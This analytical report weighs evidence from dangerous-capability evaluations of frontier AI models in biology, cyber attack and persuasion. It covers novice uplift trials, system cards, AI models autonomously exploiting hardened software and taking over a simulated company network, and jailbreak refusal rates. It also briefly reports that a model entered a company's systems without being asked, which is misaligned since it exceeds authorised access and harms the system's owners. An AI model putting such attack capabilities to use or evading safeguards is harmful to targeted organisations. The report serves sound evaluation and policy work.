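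Anthropic is more careful about CB-1 in the September card than hugobowne's summary of the April card suggests. It finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and says it has "conservatively treated" its recent models as having the ability. It also says that once a threshold's protections are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed that threshold. This is sensible for a company with limited staff, but it means the public may never get a firm answer on CB-1 and has to rely on the tests themselves for evidence.

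### Questions and answers

The best-known quiz is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems that come up in the laboratory and includes images. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists on this test, even on questions from the experts' own specialities.

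Zhang and colleagues used a strict scoring format. Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right about one time in a thousand. Experts averaged 22%. According to *Section 2*, the notes hugobowne published on Anthropic's April card, Mythos Preview scored 57% and the other models scored between 40% and 57%.

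Quizzes like this can no longer do much to rule out that a model has the knowledge needed for laboratory work. If experts can do that work despite getting fewer than a quarter of the questions right, a model that scores 57% is not short of this kind of knowledge. Models are also close to the maximum score on some longer tests. On two tasks in which a model plans how to obtain a pathogen from start to finish, the models in the April comparison scored between 0.79 and 1.00 out of 1.

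In a harder test, which is relevant to CB-2, a model must learn how biological sequences relate to function and then design new ones. Anthropic compares the results with those of 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. On average, Mythos Preview did better than three quarters of them, but it did not consistently match the top tenth. Even this test measures only one of the many skills a weapons team would need.

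### Beginners at a computer

A model's quiz score doesn't show what a beginner can do with the model, because the beginner may ask the wrong question or fail to notice a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 57 novices. Ten had backgrounds such as English or philosophy and answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47 could program and usually did one computing task each, either with models or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

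Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with access as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers with and without access. At 5% accuracy, there is one right answer for every 19 wrong. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 4.16 right for every 19 wrong, or about 18% accuracy. So access made the novices about three and a half times as accurate, a large improvement and much too large to be chance.

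On the virology test, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, a little above the experts. That comparison probably favors the novices, because they had ample time while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. On a test of molecular biology, experts scored 33% and novices with models scored 25%.

The models often scored higher on their own than novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49%, about twice the score of novices using models. Many novices evidently rejected good answers or introduced errors into them. If so, anyone willing to copy what the model wrote would get more uplift than was measured, and the measured uplift could grow as people learn to use models, even if the models stayed the same.

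Novices gained nothing from models on one task, a long virus-design problem, where they scored 58% without models and 53% with them. Both groups had received the published paper that described the method. Zhang and colleagues think this meant participants only had to read about the method, not search for it. If they are right, part of the benefit on other tasks may have come from finding the right source, which a determined person could eventually do without a model. The evidence for this is thin, however, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

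The study's main weakness for judging CB-1 is that it involved no laboratory work. It is good evidence that models give beginners expert-level answers, but it doesn't show what beginners could do with them. Its written results also come largely from ten people.

### Beginners in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 beginners in a real laboratory. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Staff taught both groups safety but no biology, and the people who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

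The participants used harmless material to work on five tasks that stood in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The numbers are too small to show that the models were useless. The success rate was 5.2% with models and 6.6% without, a ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Roughly speaking, any true effect in that range could have produced a result like this one, so models might cut a 6.6% success rate to under 2% or raise it to about 17%. If four more people with models had finished, the ratio would have doubled to about 1.6, and the result would have looked like evidence that AI helps amateurs make viruses.

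The researchers planned the trial on the assumption that 19% of people would finish without models and 40% with them. Far fewer did, and the researchers calculated afterwards that this left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would mean a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. By a rough calculation, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an improvement of that size.

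Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in a second analysis to use more of the data. They estimated that people with a model were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as people without one, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (Both intervals end at 2.62 by coincidence.) It is therefore plausible that the models lowered the success rate somewhat, made no difference, or more than doubled it. A tenfold improvement is very unlikely for these models and these people.

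The models still probably helped somewhat. The researchers' analysis gave about an 85% chance of a positive effect, though they designed it after seeing how few people had finished. People with models also got further through the work and were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. They did best at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. So although the trial found no increase in finished viruses, it didn't show that models don't help.

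An improvement of 1.42 times per task could compound over a long project, reaching about four times over four independent tasks. The trial gives no sign of this, because the same analysis estimated an improvement of only 1.32 times for the three core tasks together. And if a project includes a task that a beginner cannot do at all, it will fail however much help the beginner gets with the others.

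### Why a 2025 trial cannot settle the question for 2026

Participants in the trial mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. By November 2026 the companies had released several generations of newer models, so the upper limit of 2.62 is now weak evidence about the best model a beginner could use.

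The way the old models failed makes this more of a concern. On the DNA task they often suggested wrong sequences and wrong materials, and people with models were no more likely than those without to request the right ones. Those are mistakes about facts and design, which a better model can fix more easily than poor lab technique. In Anthropic's April exercise on writing virology protocols, plans made with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was newer than any model in the trial. The written plans improved, but a plan with four critical failures would still not work.

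Higher test scores also do not necessarily mean more uplift. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Forty per cent of those with models never uploaded a photograph, although a photograph of the dish may give a model information that a beginner cannot put into words. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. By the end, participants without models had become more convinced that AI would have helped them, while those with models had become less impressed by it. A newer model might fix some of this by asking users better questions, or the way people use it might continue to limit how much it helps. Finding out would take another trial, and its results would probably arrive after the next model's release.

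### Teams of experts

For CB-2, testers must determine whether a model can replace someone with very rare expertise. In the Mythos 5.1 assessment, specialists developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple search) to 4 (insight few experts in the world could offer). Nobody has yet given a model a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the three chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0.

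In another exercise, five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were generalists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This is close to what CB-2 describes, in which a model makes up for missing expertise. However, the teams only produced plans, and the generalists already had doctorates.

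The November exercises with Mythos 5.2 show larger time savings. The teams had 16 hours, or about two working days, for work that graders thought would take 15 working days without the model, so the model appears to have sped them up more than sevenfold. However, no team did the same work without the model for comparison. The best report, from a team of bacteriophage experts, scored no more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, according to the system card passages that thezvi quotes. In a separate exercise on rare-earth metals, 14 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, so the help seems to be with research in general rather than specific to biology.

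A team can save weeks by using a model and still end up with a poor plan, because the model is fast at some tasks and bad at others. Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 highly capable at reviewing literature and running computational analyses, but it also cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. In the September tests, Mythos 5.1 made tenfold scaling errors and gave yield and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. It also dismissed practical obstacles, then reversed its answer when challenged. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught these mistakes, while others tended to carry them forward, so a confident wrong answer is much more dangerous to a beginner's project than to an expert's.

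These findings support Anthropic's verdict on CB-2. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, also concludes that the model probably does not reach the threshold, but the reviewers criticize how Anthropic reached its verdict. The expert ratings may have come from fewer than ten people, and an average of three chemists' ratings is weak evidence when they disagree as widely as these did. Anthropic had not asked any outside group to check its conclusions on chemical and biological weapons before release, although it had done so for other risks. The reviewers also suspect that one automated test gave the model too small a budget to show its full ability.

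### What OpenAI tested in November

OpenAI has begun to test for abilities closer to its Critical level. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the card's new biology tests. In one, the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics so that it cannot have seen the answers. In another, it invents methods for predicting things such as protein stability, which are scored separately for novelty and accuracy. OpenAI calls both tests exploratory.

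The test most relevant to a weapon is a simulated laboratory run by the company Sequitur Research. GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and carry out several weeks of work on three harmless organisms, operating the instruments and recovering from its own mistakes, with no human guidance once it had started. This bears directly on the part of the Critical definition about a model working without people. But OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for a worrying result, so no score on this test would place the model above or below the line. The simulation also assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, which a lone attacker would not have.

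OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to look for dangerous ideas using a version of the model without guardrails. They reported that it did poorly at combining known concepts into creative or novel threats. Anthropic's testers found the same kind of weakness in Claude. That two companies got similar results with different models and different experts is probably the best evidence that models had not reached the upper thresholds by late 2026. The OpenAI test was narrow, however. The experts deliberately used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge, so the test shows that the model does not suggest new threats to such a user. An expert who pressed it harder might have got more.

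### Whether skill and materials are still the obstacle

The usual reply to these scores is that biology is a craft, as Steph Guerra's example of the ruined culture suggests. A beginner may also lack the equipment or fail to buy the ingredients. The best evidence for this reply is the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which about 95% of the people who had frontier models and a free laboratory did not finish the core tasks.

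Details of the trial weaken the part of the argument about skill. The researchers expected growing cells to depend most on skills people learn from a teacher, such as sterile technique and recognising healthy cells. More than half of the beginners without models managed it, far more than the researchers had expected. Fewer succeeded at assembling DNA, partly because they lacked the knowledge to choose the right materials and sequences. Five people with no AI and almost no laboratory experience completed the whole core sequence in eight weeks. The need for hands-on skill stopped most people but not everyone, and an attacker could keep trying for longer than the trial lasted.

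The trial does not test whether someone could obtain the materials. Participants did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project, and the organisers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials. Someone working alone would have to find all of these without attracting attention, which is a serious obstacle and may well be a bigger one than skill. Models might reduce this obstacle too. Anthropic tests whether its models could help someone get past the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders, although it plans to drop that test from future cards.

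Brent and McKelvey (2025) reject the reply altogether. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper, they use examples to argue that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The later laboratory trial does not directly contradict them, since a user can fail even with correct guidance. But it shows that a user with good guidance can still be far from a finished product, which is what matters for CB-1.

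Skill and materials are much less of an obstacle for a well-funded team, which can hire skilled people and buy the equipment. So the craft argument is a reason to doubt that models have reached CB-1, but it hardly applies to CB-2. On present evidence, poor judgement and a lack of original ideas keep models below CB-2. Developers could fix these weaknesses in the models themselves, even if users' laboratory skills did not improve.

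### Attempts to misuse models

In September 2026, Anthropic listed biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity that it had disrupted since December 2025. WDBO, an American broadcaster, reported that unnamed users had sought help with research that could have led to biological weapons, including a request for help making a virus more harmful. Like Boko Haram's use of chatbots, these cases are better evidence that people want such help than that it makes them more capable.

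Anthropic can only report the attempts it recognises, and harmful requests in biology can look ordinary. For example, scientists developing captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure, isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A drug company or a poisoner could ask for help with that work. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to use this ambiguity to hide their intentions.

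Safeguards also vary between products. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best performers on the same test refuse more than 90%. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 90% of the novices who had models gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards. Some may never have asked for anything a safeguard should have blocked, which weakens this evidence. Still, it means that a beginner who wanted expert answers in 2025 could usually get them, but would still have had to do the laboratory work.

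## Cyber: whether success in tests means success against defended targets

In cyber, unlike in biology, testers can let a model attempt part of the dangerous task itself. OpenAI, for example, can give a model a copy of a real web browser and see whether it can break in. In September 2026 OpenAI used evidence from tests like this to conclude that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's highest cyber threshold. However, the tests mostly leave out human opponents. A real company may have staff who notice an intruder and shut it out, and a test on unattended machines can't show how well a model would do against them.

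### What each threshold requires

An exploit is code or a technique that uses a software flaw to do something the owner would not allow, such as running an attacker's commands. Hardened systems have extra protections that make exploits difficult to write or limit the damage they do.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI restated on 1 September. The zero-day condition requires the model, without human intervention, to find unknown flaws and write functional exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". The whole-attack condition requires it to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets", given only a broad goal.

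Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.2 below its upper cyber tier because the model could not run a complete, inventive operation alone, so that tier seems closer to the whole-attack condition. Google's critical level instead depends on how much expected harm a model adds, so a model that only made human hackers faster could qualify.

Parts of OpenAI's zero-day condition are easy to test. Testers can check that an exploit is functional by running it, and that a model needed no human intervention by leaving it alone and recording what it does. "Of all severity levels" presumably means the model must be able to exploit the most serious flaws as well as minor ones.

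"Hardened" is a matter of degree. Browsers, for example, confine the code from each web page in a sandbox to keep a malicious page from reaching the rest of the computer. A browser with its sandbox switched off is still real software but much easier to attack. Evidence of success against defended targets therefore has to come from the version that customers use, with its protections on.

"Critical" could mean the software that runs a power station, or any software so widely used that a flaw in it would also affect power stations. A successful attack on a browser counts only under the broader meaning.

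"Many" is the hardest word to satisfy because it requires a count, and OpenAI has not said how many systems are enough. Good evidence would cover different kinds of products from different makers, and the testers would choose them before knowing which ones the model could break.

The whole-attack condition needs a different test, in which the model would have to get through an entire network using methods nobody had shown it. Testers would also have to decide whether a hardened target includes the people defending it.

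### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on results that were only a few days old. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use in which the model acted on its own.

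By 18 August the company was saying that Astra "may meet" the threshold, and on 1 September it said it believed the model did. In between, it collected more evidence from automated tests and from attacks on real products that its own experts supervised.

ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable code, a short description and the fix, and has to write an exploit. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% even at its lowest reasoning effort. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, scored 78.5%, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*.

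A model can get a perfect score even if many of its attempts fail, because it has five attempts at each flaw and receives full marks if any of them gives it complete control over what code runs. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of success on every attempt. It will fail all five attempts at a given flaw with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so its chance of a perfect score on all 41 flaws is 0.99⁴¹, or about two in three.

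OpenAI also suspected contamination, meaning that Astra had learned about the flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and broke in using a different flaw, from 2024, that it recalled. An attacker could also use a remembered flaw, but this success is poor evidence that the model can find new ones.

To avoid this problem, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra's training data ends in April. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less computing power. It also found two zero-days in V8 that were not part of the test and used them in its exploits. These two are better evidence for the zero-day condition than all 41 successes on the older test, because nobody had written about the flaws, so they could not have been in its training data.

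The supervised attacks came closest to the wording of the threshold. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way in. They watched for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself on parts of the problem. After 29 hours it had an exploit that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that release. It did so in another 12 hours.

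In the other supervised attack, Astra took less than 12 hours to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI's announcement says the model combined several flaws to do this, while the system card, published two days later, says one flaw was enough to finish the exploit. The attacker must already have access to the machine for this attack to work, and the browser attack requires the victim to open a file. An attacker with both exploits for the same computer could go from one opened file to full control, but OpenAI tested them separately.

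### Whether two targets count as "many"

The supervised attacks covered one browser and one operating system, which OpenAI had not chosen at random. Even if it had, success against both would be weak evidence about other software. A model that could break only 22% of all hardened systems would still succeed against two random ones about 5% of the time, so the evidence can't exclude a share that low. But 22% of the world's hardened systems would be a great many, so the verdict could be right even if Astra failed against most targets.

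Other tests cover more products but include fewer defences. In OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, a model tries to exploit 22 pieces of software of the kinds the company uses internally, and all but one of the flaws were previously unknown. Astra succeeded on ten, compared with one for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ten looks much closer to "many". But each piece of software is only one layer of defence, and OpenAI runs it inside others, so breaking it would not get an attacker very far.

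OpenAI also hired Irregular, a security company that specialises in testing AI models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on 226 challenges involving current software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found zero-days in a widely used database system and a recent mobile phone, among other products. A flaw in the phone let an app that had permission only to read text messages change or delete them.

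Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. Astra wrote a working exploit for a common browser's code engine, but the test had the sandbox switched off. On an ordinary computer, the attacker would have needed a second exploit to escape the sandbox. Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category, called Elite.

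This is a problem for OpenAI's verdict, because both of its conditions are about hardened targets. The results could still be compatible. OpenAI let Astra work on its browser for 41 hours in total with up to 64 copies, and long, expensive attempts may succeed where shorter ones fail. Seven challenges is also a very small sample. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving each would fail all seven about 6% of the time. Irregular's difficulty levels may also be a poor match for what AI models find hard, since Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges but only 30% of the Medium ones.

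In its public summary, OpenAI says Astra can exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The threshold is stricter because it allows no human intervention. A model that needed a hint every few hours would fit the summary but not meet the threshold. In the supervised tests, Astra needed almost no help apart from being told to try again on the official browser, so this difference matters less than the small number of targets.

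On the published evidence, OpenAI had clearly shown by September that Astra could meet the zero-day condition for some hardened products. Extending that conclusion to many products was a reasonable judgement, because Astra had done well on very different kinds of software and OpenAI had no reason to think it had picked the only two hardened products the model could break. But a sceptic could accept every result and still say that OpenAI had not shown that Astra could meet the condition for many products.

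GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol have since received the Critical rating too, according to the November system card for GPT-6.2 quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Why Anthropic reached a different verdict

Claude Mythos 5.2 is very good at finding flaws, even though Anthropic placed it below its upper cyber tier. Help Net Security reported that it rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws in a test, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 without safeguards. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it had tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

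The definitions explain at least part of the difference. A model that could write exploits for hundreds of hardened products but failed partway through long operations would be Critical under OpenAI's definition and below the upper tier under Anthropic's. If CSIS was right about the zero-days that Claude Mythos Preview exploited on its own, an Anthropic model may have met OpenAI's zero-day condition in April, four months before OpenAI raised the possibility for Astra.

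The models may differ as well. Rediscovering a published flaw is easier than exploiting an unknown one, and Anthropic's score covers only the easier task. To find out how much of the disagreement comes from the models, someone would have to test Astra and Mythos 5.2 on the same hardened targets, with equal computing budgets and time.

The two verdicts have led to surprisingly similar restrictions on users. OpenAI lets ordinary users of Astra check code for security problems but refuses to write exploits for them. Anthropic lets users at every access level look for flaws in source code, according to its September system card for Mythos 5.1, and its public Fable models also block requests for exploits. Both companies reserve the more dangerous work for customers they have vetted. The main practical difference is that OpenAI's Critical rating brings extra requirements inside the company, even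 for a model it never releases.

### The UK institute's first networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models from several companies, so its results are useful for tracking progress. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarised two years of this work in December 2025. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, the year a model first completed an expert-level task.

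AISI also measures a cyber time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the task takes human experts. A model with a two-hour horizon can usually do tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model may need only minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The change raises the implied growth in the horizon from about 2.8 times a year to about 5.9 times.

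Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. They completed nearly all of the longest tasks, even though AISI limited how much text they could process on each one. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that the longest task would take an expert about 12 hours. Without the text limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer calculate a horizon. AISI can tell from these tasks that the models have passed a certain level, but not how far past it they are, so the size of the jump in spring 2026 is uncertain.

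Most of these tasks test one skill at a time, such as finding a flaw in a website. AISI uses cyber ranges to test whether a model can combine these skills. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step takeover of a company network. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on industrial equipment. In results published in May, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. When AISI published an earlier assessment of GPT-5.5, described in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, no model had solved Cooling Tower.

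With only ten attempts, luck can affect the results considerably. By a standard calculation, the 95% Wilson interval, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate of about 11% to 60%, and 6 in 10 with about 31% to 83%. Mythos Preview may well have been better than GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, but two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about one time in four.

Even the low end of these ranges could be useful to an attacker. A model that succeeds 11% of the time has about a 69% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. A tester can restart a simulation after each failure, whereas a failed attempt against a real company may alert the defenders and make the next one harder. But criminals can also try ten different companies, and may not care which one they get into.

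### A harder network

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a range meant to withstand every model released in 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) covers the results, which AISI published on 1 December. The range simulates a firm that does sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for its offices, administrators and researchers. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberate way in.

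The model started on a computer connected to the network, without a username or password. Its goal was to obtain a scrambled copy of the main administrator's password for the research systems, which an intruder can use in place of the password itself. AISI told it nothing else. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it was able to finish, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. By the same calculation as before, 12 successes in 12 put the true rate above about 76%. Chance can't explain the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models, though it might explain the gap between 3 and 6 successes out of 10.

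The typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, released less than three months earlier. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive.

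OpenAI's whole-attack condition requires novel strategies, so how the models succeeded matters. They formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report, presents this behaviour as support for OpenAI's verdict that both models are Critical. This behaviour is better evidence for the whole-attack condition than anything OpenAI published in September, because the models had a broad goal, a whole network and no planted route.

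It still falls short of proof. The simulated network had several weaknesses that a well-run company might not have:

- Because of a mistake in the router settings, the models could reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside. An intruder would normally have to earn that position.
- AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation. This matters a great deal when the goal is to steal a password.
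- The computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- Automatic protection software was running, but no person or AI was watching the network or responding to the attack.

AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and to test models from both outside and inside it. Its result so far supports the claim that a model already inside a fairly well-protected, unattended network can take it over, which is a narrower claim than the headlines made.

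In other ways the test was harder than reality. The simulated firm had no employees for the model to trick and no forgotten old computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that the network may have been more secure than many live ones. AISI also didn't try to find the models' limits. A larger budget, better software around the model or a human adviser could improve the results.

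It is also unclear how the result applies to companies that manage logins through cloud services, as most now do. Zero Energy kept everything on the company's own machines. An attacker who has mastered that kind of network might find a cloud-based one harder or easier, depending on how carefully the company set it up.

### What a defender changes

In May AISI said its evidence did not show how models would perform against defended company systems, and the December result does not settle the question. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

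A defender has many chances to catch an attack like the one on Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra typically spent more than 15 hours in the network, much of it on experiments. Each experiment might leave traces, such as a strange connection or a crashed service. A security team that noticed a trace in the tenth hour could disconnect the machine and end the attack. Fouad Matin of OpenAI was fairly relaxed about brute-force attacks in December 2025 for the same reason.

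Irregular's results partly support this view. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the average success rate on its tasks in finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%. On tasks that required avoiding detection, it rose only from 51% to 52%. If a real attack required three independent acts of evasion, each with a 52% chance of success, all three would succeed about 14% of the time. The real figure would depend on the defences, but the test scores suggest that OpenAI's models have improved much faster at exploiting flaws than at avoiding detection.

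This is a good reason not to treat a cyber range score as a prediction of real attacks, but a weaker reason to feel safe, because many organisations have no capable security team and some that do don't watch at night. Models may also get better at evasion once developers or attackers train them for it. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly sees.

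Attackers must also get past the developer's safeguards, which AISI had switched off for its tests. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through, but the test did not include OpenAI's filters, account checks and monitoring. After the AISI results, OpenAI pointed out that the institute had tested a pre-release version (TRT Haber, *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*).

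### Attackers and defenders outside the laboratory

Real attacks provide limited evidence about the most capable models. In Anthropic's 2026 threat report, the models that sped up criminals' work did not include Mythos. Rik Ferguson, a vice president at the security company Forescout, told ITPro in May that AI tools were now "a standard part of the attacker toolkit". His company sells protection against attacks, but the claim fits Anthropic's cases. Neither source describes a criminal giving a model a broad goal and leaving it to break into a well-defended network on its own.

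A major attack in late November may turn out to be more relevant. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions lost many of its online services, and on the fifth day millions of people who rely on benefits still could not use those services, according to TRT Haber. Press reports called the attack AI-assisted, which could mean that a model found a way into the systems or that it wrote a few convincing emails. The government had not named the attackers. Until investigators explain what the AI did, the attack is evidence that large public services are vulnerable, but not that a model has crossed a threshold.

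Models have also entered real companies' systems without being asked to, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July. Those incidents are evidence that some live defences fail against current models, and they also raise a separate problem of control.

Defenders use the same models and have some advantages. They own the source code, can search it before releasing a product, and don't have to hide. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said his team had used Claude models all year to strengthen the Firefox browser, and that each round left fewer and subtler bugs. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding flaws, perhaps because a better model finds bugs that earlier ones missed. The earlier rounds had not made Firefox safe from the next model, and whoever uses that model first has an advantage.

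Finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix, and attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was. ExploitBench simulates this situation by giving the model a known flaw and its fix. Astra's perfect score is weak evidence about zero-days but good evidence that a capable model could attack people who are slow to update. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours rather than days. Hospitals and factories may find this difficult, because an update can interrupt equipment they need to keep running.

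The NCSC also tells organisations to disconnect anything that doesn't need the internet, watch for intruders continuously and practise recovering from an attack. Haigh said this advice wasn't new but had become more urgent. Part of the urgency comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Citing AISI, he said these models are four to six months behind the best ones, and he expected them to reach Astra's level in cyber during 2027. Astra was released in September, so a lag of four to six months would mean they reach it between January and March. An attacker could then use a model as capable as Astra in cyber without asking OpenAI for access, and could remove any refusals its developer had trained into it.

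## Persuasion: whether changing minds in experiments is harmful manipulation

Changing someone's mind, unlike breaking into a stranger's computer, is usually not wrong, and teachers, doctors and charities do it every day. A threshold for persuasion therefore has to define what kind of influence is harmful as well as how much counts as large. Developers, lawmakers and researchers have not agreed on either definition.

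### Why this threshold is the least settled

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a critical level for harmful manipulation on 22 September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) described the new category as covering models so persuasive that they can change users' beliefs. The level itself is much more demanding than that description, which a good advertisement could meet. Under the current wording, from April 2026, a model must be able to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in particular high-stakes situations, and it must be reasonable to expect additional harm on a severe scale as a result. Google calls the level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. It also argues against very costly security for such a model, because the harm would come relatively slowly and society could defend itself.

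OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, so a missing persuasion rating in one of its system cards doesn't mean the company tested the model and found it harmless.

The European Union's AI Act regulates how AI is used rather than what it is able to do. Article 5 bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation as a risk that developers should assess, alongside weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), both texts define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes.

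Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion by the process used to change someone's mind. A rational persuader gives people facts and sound reasons and lets them think it over, while a manipulator deliberately gets around their ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

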